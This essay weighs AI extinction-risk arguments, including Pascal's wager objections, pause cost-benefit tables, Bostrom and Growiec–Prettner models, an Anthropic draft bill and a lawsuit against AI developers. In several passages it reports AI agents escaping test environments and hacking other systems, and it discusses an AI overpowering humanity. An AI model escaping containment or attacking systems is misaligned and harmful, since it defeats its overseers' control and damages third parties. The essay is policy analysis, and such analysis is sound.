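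Another reader imagined that we receive a reliable but vague message that aliens will arrive in 20 years. We would have no past cases and no useful theory, yet nobody would say that we shouldn't prepare. So a danger isn't negligible just because we can't put a number on it. But the story doesn't show that AI is a similar case, because in it we already know the aliens are coming.

A third reply was that governments can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. If the official accepts the advocate's other figures but turns down her proposed law on safety tests, he is treating the risk as below 1 in 80,000, whether or not he has calculated that figure. He can avoid that conclusion only by disputing the other figures, which may be as uncertain as the risk.

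A reader also made the best addition to Narayanan and Kapoor's case, by asking what people assume about efforts to prevent catastrophe when they estimate p(doom). For an asteroid, you can work out the chance of impact if nobody acts, then how much a deflection mission would reduce it. For climate change, you can at least describe a world that keeps emitting. But companies already try to make AI obey instructions, because disobedient products don't sell, so there is no clear line between ordinary development and safety work. There is good reason to doubt that commercial safety work will be enough, since, as someone objected, a factory farmer also has a commercial reason to keep cows alive and doesn't treat them well. But the baseline risk is still undefined. Two people could both put p(doom) at 10 per cent when one assumes that safety research grows tenfold and the other that it stops.

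### Belief without a track record

Advocates usually answer the charge that their argument is "Pascalian" by pointing out that their probabilities are large. An Effective Altruism Forum user who had watched this exchange many times thought the answer misses the sceptics' main objection, which is to changing laws and using political power on the basis of subjective beliefs not grounded in any empirical record. Pascal's wager needs no such record, because it requires only a probability above zero. On this reading, a sceptic who says that an advocate's 10 per cent estimate came from nowhere is still making the Pascalian objection.

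This reading fits Shendruk and also Szabo, whose complaint about Pascal's scams was mostly about poor evidence. It explains why citing a higher p(doom) persuades so few people who make the objection. But Yudkowsky and Brennan answer a different objection, and calling both Pascalian has caused a lot of confusion. A 50 per cent estimate such as Irving's is far too high to count as a mugging on the usual definition, but on this reading it could be as suspect as 1 in a sextillion.

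If the sceptic means that nobody may act on a danger before it has a track record, the rule is too strict, because nobody would survive to learn from a technology that killed everyone. Before the first atomic test, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It would have been absurd to ignore the question just because there had been no earlier tests, and they calculated from known physics that the atmosphere wouldn't ignite. Nobody can do an equivalent calculation for the goals of a future AI, so the case for action has to rest on evidence about each step of the argument.

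Some of that evidence now exists. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems, and the Forum author gave such incidents as one reason for a higher estimate. They are evidence about whether AI will act in ways its makers didn't intend and whether its makers can contain it. The incidents also made the author more hopeful that people will catch a rogue AI in time, because they were visible and companies and officials had reacted to them. There is no comparable evidence for the step in which an AI overpowers all of humanity, so the sceptic's demand for a track record is hardest to meet there.

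## What policies each framing can justify

Officials have to decide which measures to take even without a track record for AI. Whether they can justify a measure depends on the probability of catastrophe, the share of that probability the measure would remove, and its cost. The advocate's $100 billion law on safety tests would be worth its cost at any risk above about 1 in 80,000. So would a $1 billion research programme that removed a thousandth of the risk. A worldwide ban on advanced AI would cost far more, so only a much higher risk would justify it.

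| Claim | Probability of catastrophe | Measures it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny odds | Below 1 in a million | A search for better evidence, and little else unless you count future generations |
| Small but ordinary odds | 1 in a million to 1 in 100 | Safety research, monitoring, incident reports and inexpensive tests |
| Moderate risk | 1 to 20 per cent | Licensing, compulsory testing, limits on acceptable risk, perhaps a short pause |
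| Likely doom | Above 50 per cent | A halt or a treaty, even at great cost |

Each row applies only if the measure would work. For example, someone who expects doom because nobody could enforce a treaty has little reason to support one.

Critics object when an advocate argues from one row of the table and asks for a measure that belongs further down. In one online exchange, a supporter of an immediate pause argued that a 1 per cent risk is not a Pascal's mugging, and that governments already do a lot about climate change, where catastrophe may be about that likely. The critic replied that hardly any environmentalists use this argument to demand an immediate pause on all industry. The supporter answered that a misaligned superintelligence would be fatal as soon as it existed, whereas carbon dioxide does its damage slowly, and added that the real risk was more like 50 per cent. A 50 per cent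 risk could support a pause, but on the supporter's own comparison with climate change, a 1 per cent risk supports something like the rules on emissions.

Brennan's proposal in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* fits the paper's 1 per cent estimate better. Brennan wants heavy regulation, including a ban on deploying advanced AI that nobody has verified to be aligned. But Brennan also writes that we should go ahead freely only with technologies we know for certain won't cause extinction. Taken literally, that would rule out almost everything, because someone can always imagine a way for a new technology to kill us all.

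### A low bar for large harms

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the O-rings, the seals in its booster rockets. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rockets, had warned of a catastrophe six months earlier, and the day before the launch they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers.

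Price argues that the burden of proof should be heavier for dismissing a warning about extinction than for investigating it. Similarly, courts let some guilty people go free because convicting an innocent person is worse, and emergency rooms examine many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack. Price was criticizing a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He thought its editors couldn't possibly have had the expertise to be so sure.

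The Thiokol engineers had helped design the part they were worried about, and Price concedes that AI researchers are not in that position. The engineers were asking NASA to postpone one launch, not to give up spaceflight, and the delay would have been minor compared with losing a crew. The story is a good argument for taking warnings seriously and accepting some delay, but a ban needs further support.

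Price also considers the objection that his principle lets a mugger forbid anything by describing a bad enough disaster. He calls this a reasonable point and says any practical answer will have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. He then argues that the objection isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". This is a good answer if those estimates are roughly right. But his case for acting on AI then depends on the moderate-risk claim, and the severity of the harm lowers the standard that claim has to meet. And if the people raising the concern are also the only ones who judge how likely the disaster is, nobody can correct them when they exaggerate.

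Other industries have put numbers on the risks they accept. Under US aviation rules, designers are expected to show that a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The table compares other figures with estimates of AI risk, which are spread evenly over the years they cover.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Loss of a space shuttle, NASA managers' target | 1 in 100,000 per launch |
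| Loss of a space shuttle, NASA engineers' estimate | 1 in 100 per launch |
| Serious accident to a commercial flight, Price's rough figure | 1 in 10 million per flight |
| Damage to a reactor's core, US regulators' guideline | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
| Human extinction from AI, superforecasters' median | about 1 in 20,000 per year |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, Ord's estimate | about 1 in 1,000 per year |

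Even the superforecasters' estimate, which worried researchers think is far too low, implies about a 1 in 20,000 chance each year that AI kills everyone. That is about half the yearly chance of core damage that US regulators allow for a reactor, and core damage often kills nobody. No regulator would license a power station with a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of killing everyone.

Price suggests treating the airline figure as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from AI. If the limit were lowered in proportion to the number of lives at stake, it would be around 1 in 500 trillion, since a flight carries perhaps 150 people and the world has about 55 million times as many. Nobody could show that any technology was that safe, so a workable rule has to stop tightening the limit at some point. A regulator would struggle to apply even the airline figure itself, because nobody can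 calculate how likely an AI is to fail. A licence would have to depend on test results and security standards instead.

### What a pause has to achieve

The strongest argument against delay comes from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to establish the case for caution. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure nearly all diseases and reverse ageing. If he is right, each year of delay would mean up to 62 million preventable deaths, or about 1 in every 130 people.

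Someone who doubts this might count only the income that a pause would lose. Suppose a one-year pause costs the world $1 trillion, and governments value a life at $1 million, less than the $10 million the official's richer country uses. The lost income is then worth as much as a million lives. The table counts only people alive now and shows what share of the risk the pause would have to remove to break even.

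| Risk without a pause | If delay costs 62 million lives | If delay costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per cent | More than all of it | More than all of it |
| 5 per cent | 15 per cent | 0.24 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 0.8 per cent | 0.01 per cent |

The middle row starts from 5 per cent of 8.2 billion people, which is 410 million expected deaths. The 62 million lives lost to delay are 15 per cent of that number.

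At a risk of 0.01 per cent, the expected death toll is only 820,000, so the pause isn't justified on either assumption. (At $10 million a life, it would break even on the second if it removed about an eighth of the risk.) At 90 per cent, almost any pause that does some good is worthwhile. At 5 per cent, the answer depends mostly on whether you believe superintelligence would soon end ageing and disease. On Bostrom's assumption, a ten-year pause would lead to 620 million deaths, more than the expected deaths from a 5 per cent risk, so only someone who expects much less from superintelligence could defend a pause that long. At 90 per cent, the same pause would have to remove about 8 per cent of the risk to be worthwhile.

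A pause reduces the risk only if researchers learn something during it. Bostrom's paper assumes that safety work cuts the remaining risk by a fixed fraction each year. The best time to launch is when another year of delay would lose more expected years of life through deaths in that year than it would save through safety progress. With a starting risk of 5 per cent, his formula gives no wait if the risk falls by a tenth each year, and a wait of about seven months if it halves each year. With a starting risk of 90 per cent, the wait is about 15 years at the slower rate and just under five at the faster one. At 0.01 per cent, there is no wait at either rate.

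Bostrom's formula overstates how many people would die during a wait. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that 1 in 40 of them therefore dies each year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day works out to 1 in 130 a year, because most deaths among people alive today are further off. With the lower death rate, the seven-month wait grows to more than two years.

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after companies can build human-level AI, since researchers will then have the real system to study. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and pausing briefly before full deployment. This plan works only if companies are willing and able to stop when competition is fiercest.

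### Why 97 per cent and 0.28 per cent can both be answers

In his simplest model, Bostrom compares building superintelligence now with never building it. He assumes people would live another 40 years without it and about 1,400 with it if they survive its arrival, since they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Building it lengthens the average life as long as the risk of extinction is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

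The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They imagine a planner choosing between ordinary growth of 1.75 per cent a year and building AI that raises growth to 30 per cent but may kill everyone immediately. The planner discounts the future by 3 per cent a year. The best choice depends on how much people gain from becoming extremely rich.

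| What the model assumes | Highest risk of extinction worth taking |
|---|---|
| Bostrom: every extra year of life is equally valuable | 97 per cent |
| Growiec and Prettner: each doubling of consumption adds the same benefit | 45 per cent |
| Growiec and Prettner, preferred version: the benefit of consumption has a ceiling | 0.28 per cent |
| Growiec and Prettner: the ceiling is half as high | 0.001 per cent |

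If there is a limit to how good wealth can make life, no amount of growth compensates for much risk of losing everything. On the preferred version of this argument, the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is too high a risk to accept. That estimate includes the chance that nobody builds such an AI by 2100, so the risk they would assign if someone does must be higher.

Even with no ceiling, the paper's planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. The planner's economy grows at 30 per cent a year, so consumption rises eightfold in seven or eight years, and the sacrifice would put people that far behind on the same growth path. This is still a large sacrifice, and it supports the economists' view that the world spends far too little on safety, but it doesn't show that people should live on an eighth of today's income.

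Growiec and Prettner also leave out longer lives, and they acknowledge that including them would favour building the AI. So two planners, one who believed Bostrom about medicine and one who cared mainly about income, could agree exactly on p(doom) and still disagree about whether to build the AI.

Bostrom says that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't by itself support any policy. It considers only people who already exist, which is why it reads so differently from his 2003 argument that cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is worth ten million years of delay. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless calls the paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter under the LessWrong version expected people to use it as a motte-and-bailey, with a correct calculation about life expectancy supporting a vague feeling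 that faster is better. The reply was that the paper examines one element of a fuller moral view. That is a fair defence of the paper, but anyone who quotes its 97 per cent figure without the assumptions behind it is open to the charge that sceptics usually make against people who warn of doom.

### The wager in reverse

An advocate who relies on tiny odds must also count small chances of large losses from delay. Superintelligence might, for example, protect us from engineered pandemics. Ord estimates the existential risk from these at 3 per cent over the next century, or about 0.03 per cent a year. If superintelligence would end that danger, a one-year pause would add about 0.03 percentage points to the total risk.

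Suppose the risk from AI is only 0.01 per cent. Even a perfect pause can't remove more than 0.01 points, which is less than the risk that pausing adds, so it makes extinction more likely. Counting 10¹⁶ or 10⁵² future people doesn't change this, because extinction from any cause would prevent them from existing. If the risk from AI is 5 per cent, the pause only needs to remove more than 0.6 per cent of that risk, a much easier test than the one in the table above. Counting future generations therefore strengthens the case for a pause when the risk from AI is moderate, but can reverse it when that risk is tiny.

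Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs a background risk that builds up over time against a single risk taken at launch. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a launch risk of a few per cent. Growiec and Prettner reply that the background risk is several orders of magnitude smaller than the risk from misaligned AI, and that AI could also increase the background risk by designing pathogens. Their first point would persuade only someone who already thinks the risk from AI is substantial.

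A pause might also never end. Bostrom compares those deciding when to launch with a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but always thinks "not today". If a pause had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a permanent ban, someone who thinks humanity's potential depends on advanced AI should add 0.1 percentage points to the risk of pausing. An opponent of regulation could assume a far smaller chance, multiply it by 10⁵² future lives and still conclude that a pause is unjustified, but that would have the same weakness as the tiny-odds argument for acting on AI risk.

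### When nothing happens

If an advocate is right that the risk is 1 per cent, no catastrophe happens 99 times out of 100. The critic in the exchange about pausing thought that militant campaigning would ruin the movement's reputation in all those cases and leave it weaker when a more dangerous generation of AI arrived. Bostrom lists the same worry among the ways a call for a pause could backfire.

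The harm from a false alarm could easily exceed the campaign's benefit. In an invented example, a campaign today removes a tenth of a 1 per cent risk, or 0.1 percentage points. A later generation of AI carries a 10 per cent risk, and trusted warnings would remove a fifth of that, or 2 points. If a false alarm today makes those later warnings half as effective, 1 point of that reduction is lost, ten times what the campaign gains. A campaign that built institutions for the later danger might do much more good than harm, but the case for it is incomplete if it ignores the possible damage to later warnings.

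The supporter of the pause was happy to accept the loss of reputation, and pointed out that humanity might survive *because* of the warnings. That's possible, but people would also survive a false alarm, so survival alone wouldn't show which had happened. If NASA had waited for warm weather and *Challenger* had flown safely, the Thiokol engineers might have looked overcautious too.

Advocates who state the odds honestly have some protection if no disaster comes, because a quiet decade is only weak evidence against an estimate of 1 per cent. Those who let listeners believe that doom was coming can't defend themselves this way, even if they privately put the risk at 1 per cent. Measures proportionate to the risk also help. After a dry decade, a town that paid for flood gauges is less likely to feel cheated than one that moved everyone out.

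### Measures worth taking anyway

Some measures can be justified without any particular p(doom). Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can estimate the risk well enough to guide policy. They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from accidents and attacks instead of relying on preventing anyone from building dangerous systems. The Vox article *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview* describes the outlook behind this, in which AI is a big change like electricity and society can adapt to it with safety research and the right regulations.

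Resilience measures include hospitals that can run without their computers, better-defended power grids and faster vaccine production. These would be worth having even if AI turned out to be harmless, because they also protect against human hackers and natural viruses. They would help against many of the ways in which AI might cause a disaster, but recovery requires survivors who are still in charge. Resilience may stop a clumsy AI or make a takeover harder, but someone who expects a superintelligence to overcome every defence will want to prevent people from building it. Everyone in the dispute can therefore support resilience, but only those who think the worst outcomes are very unlikely can consider it sufficient.

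In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), on his blog Pluralistic, the writer Cory Doctorow responds to the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who appeared with him on a panel in Montreal and insisted that it was wildly irresponsible not to take precautions against superhuman AI. Doctorow thinks AI isn't intelligent and won't become so. He sees Bengio's argument as a version of Pascal's wager and asks, "how do you know when you've lost?" People have spent $1.4 trillion trying to build a godlike machine, he writes, and if another $3 trillion doesn't produce one, somebody will ask for more.

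This doesn't answer Bengio, because he wants precautions and the trillions went mostly to building what he is worried about. But a version of the question does apply to safety advocates, who should be able to say what evidence would lead them to ask for less, as the advocate of the safety tests did.

Doctorow then proposes a bargain. Bengio wants AI that is open, auditable and run as an international public good. Doctorow regards large corporations as the artificial life forms already out of our control, and wants public alternatives to their software. He suggests building those alternatives together now, and promises to help fight any dangerous AI that still threatens afterwards. Each side can accept this for its own reasons without changing its p(doom). The bargain would be less attractive to someone whose p(doom) is 90 per cent, who may doubt that there is time or worry that openness would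 put dangerous systems in more hands.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

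The bill's threshold of fifty casualties is low, but its requirement that the harm be "imminent" is demanding and applies however large the harm is. If a model had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone at some point in the next five years, its 82 million expected deaths would be over a million times the threshold, yet the government might fail to block it because nobody could show that the danger was close. A model that was about to help somebody kill 51 people would easily meet the bill's test. Under Price's principle, the government would need less proof as the potential harm grew.

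The draft also puts the burden of proof on the government. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that nothing directs the court to consider the harm of not blocking it.

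Critics complain that advocates defend a halt with an argument that supports only research. The bill has the opposite problem, because it requires less than the risk estimates from Anthropic's Hubinger and Amodei would support. Both estimates start at around 10 per cent, which is enough to justify licensing and strict tests. The bill requires outside evaluators to examine the companies' models and report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but the evaluators can certify themselves and the companies can pay them. A rival bill already before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would set standards for evaluators.

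A company may have good reason to fear officials who can block its products at will, and Hashim thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's treatment by a capricious executive branch. But Congress could keep the court as a safeguard and still tell it to weigh the size and probability of the harm on both sides. Hashim also credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security and on models that escape containment. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a company spokesperson called the draft's contents "sensible policies". After criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws.

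### The lawsuit to halt frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own statements that their technology could one day destroy humanity. The nonprofits say that no other industry is allowed to treat its unsafe products, "much less ones that could kill us all", as inevitable.

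Like Coxon's warning, "could kill us all" gives no probability, so it can't support a halt by itself. The companies' estimates give stronger support. If Amodei's lower figure of 10 per cent is right and his "catastrophic outcome" means extinction, a one-year halt would break even if it removed about 8 per cent of that risk, even assuming the delay led to 62 million deaths. That seems achievable if every leading developer stops and uses the time for safety work. It is harder if the order covers five American companies while developers elsewhere continue. Justifying a long halt would require either a higher estimate of the risk or a much lower estimate of the deaths caused by delay.

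The lawsuit doesn't depend on such a calculation, though. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and names five practices as unlawful, including the development of superintelligence and of AI that improves itself. If a practice is illegal, a judge can stop it without deciding whether stopping it would do more good than harm. At the time of the article, the companies had not yet responded and no court had ruled on the claims.

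The plaintiffs' two kinds of evidence also support different court orders. The hacking incidents have already happened, including an attack by OpenAI's ChatGPT on another AI company in July. A judge who found those incidents persuasive but thought extinction too speculative would have grounds to require better containment and testing. To justify stopping development altogether, the plaintiffs need the judge to accept either their reading of the law or a substantial probability that the companies' warnings are right.
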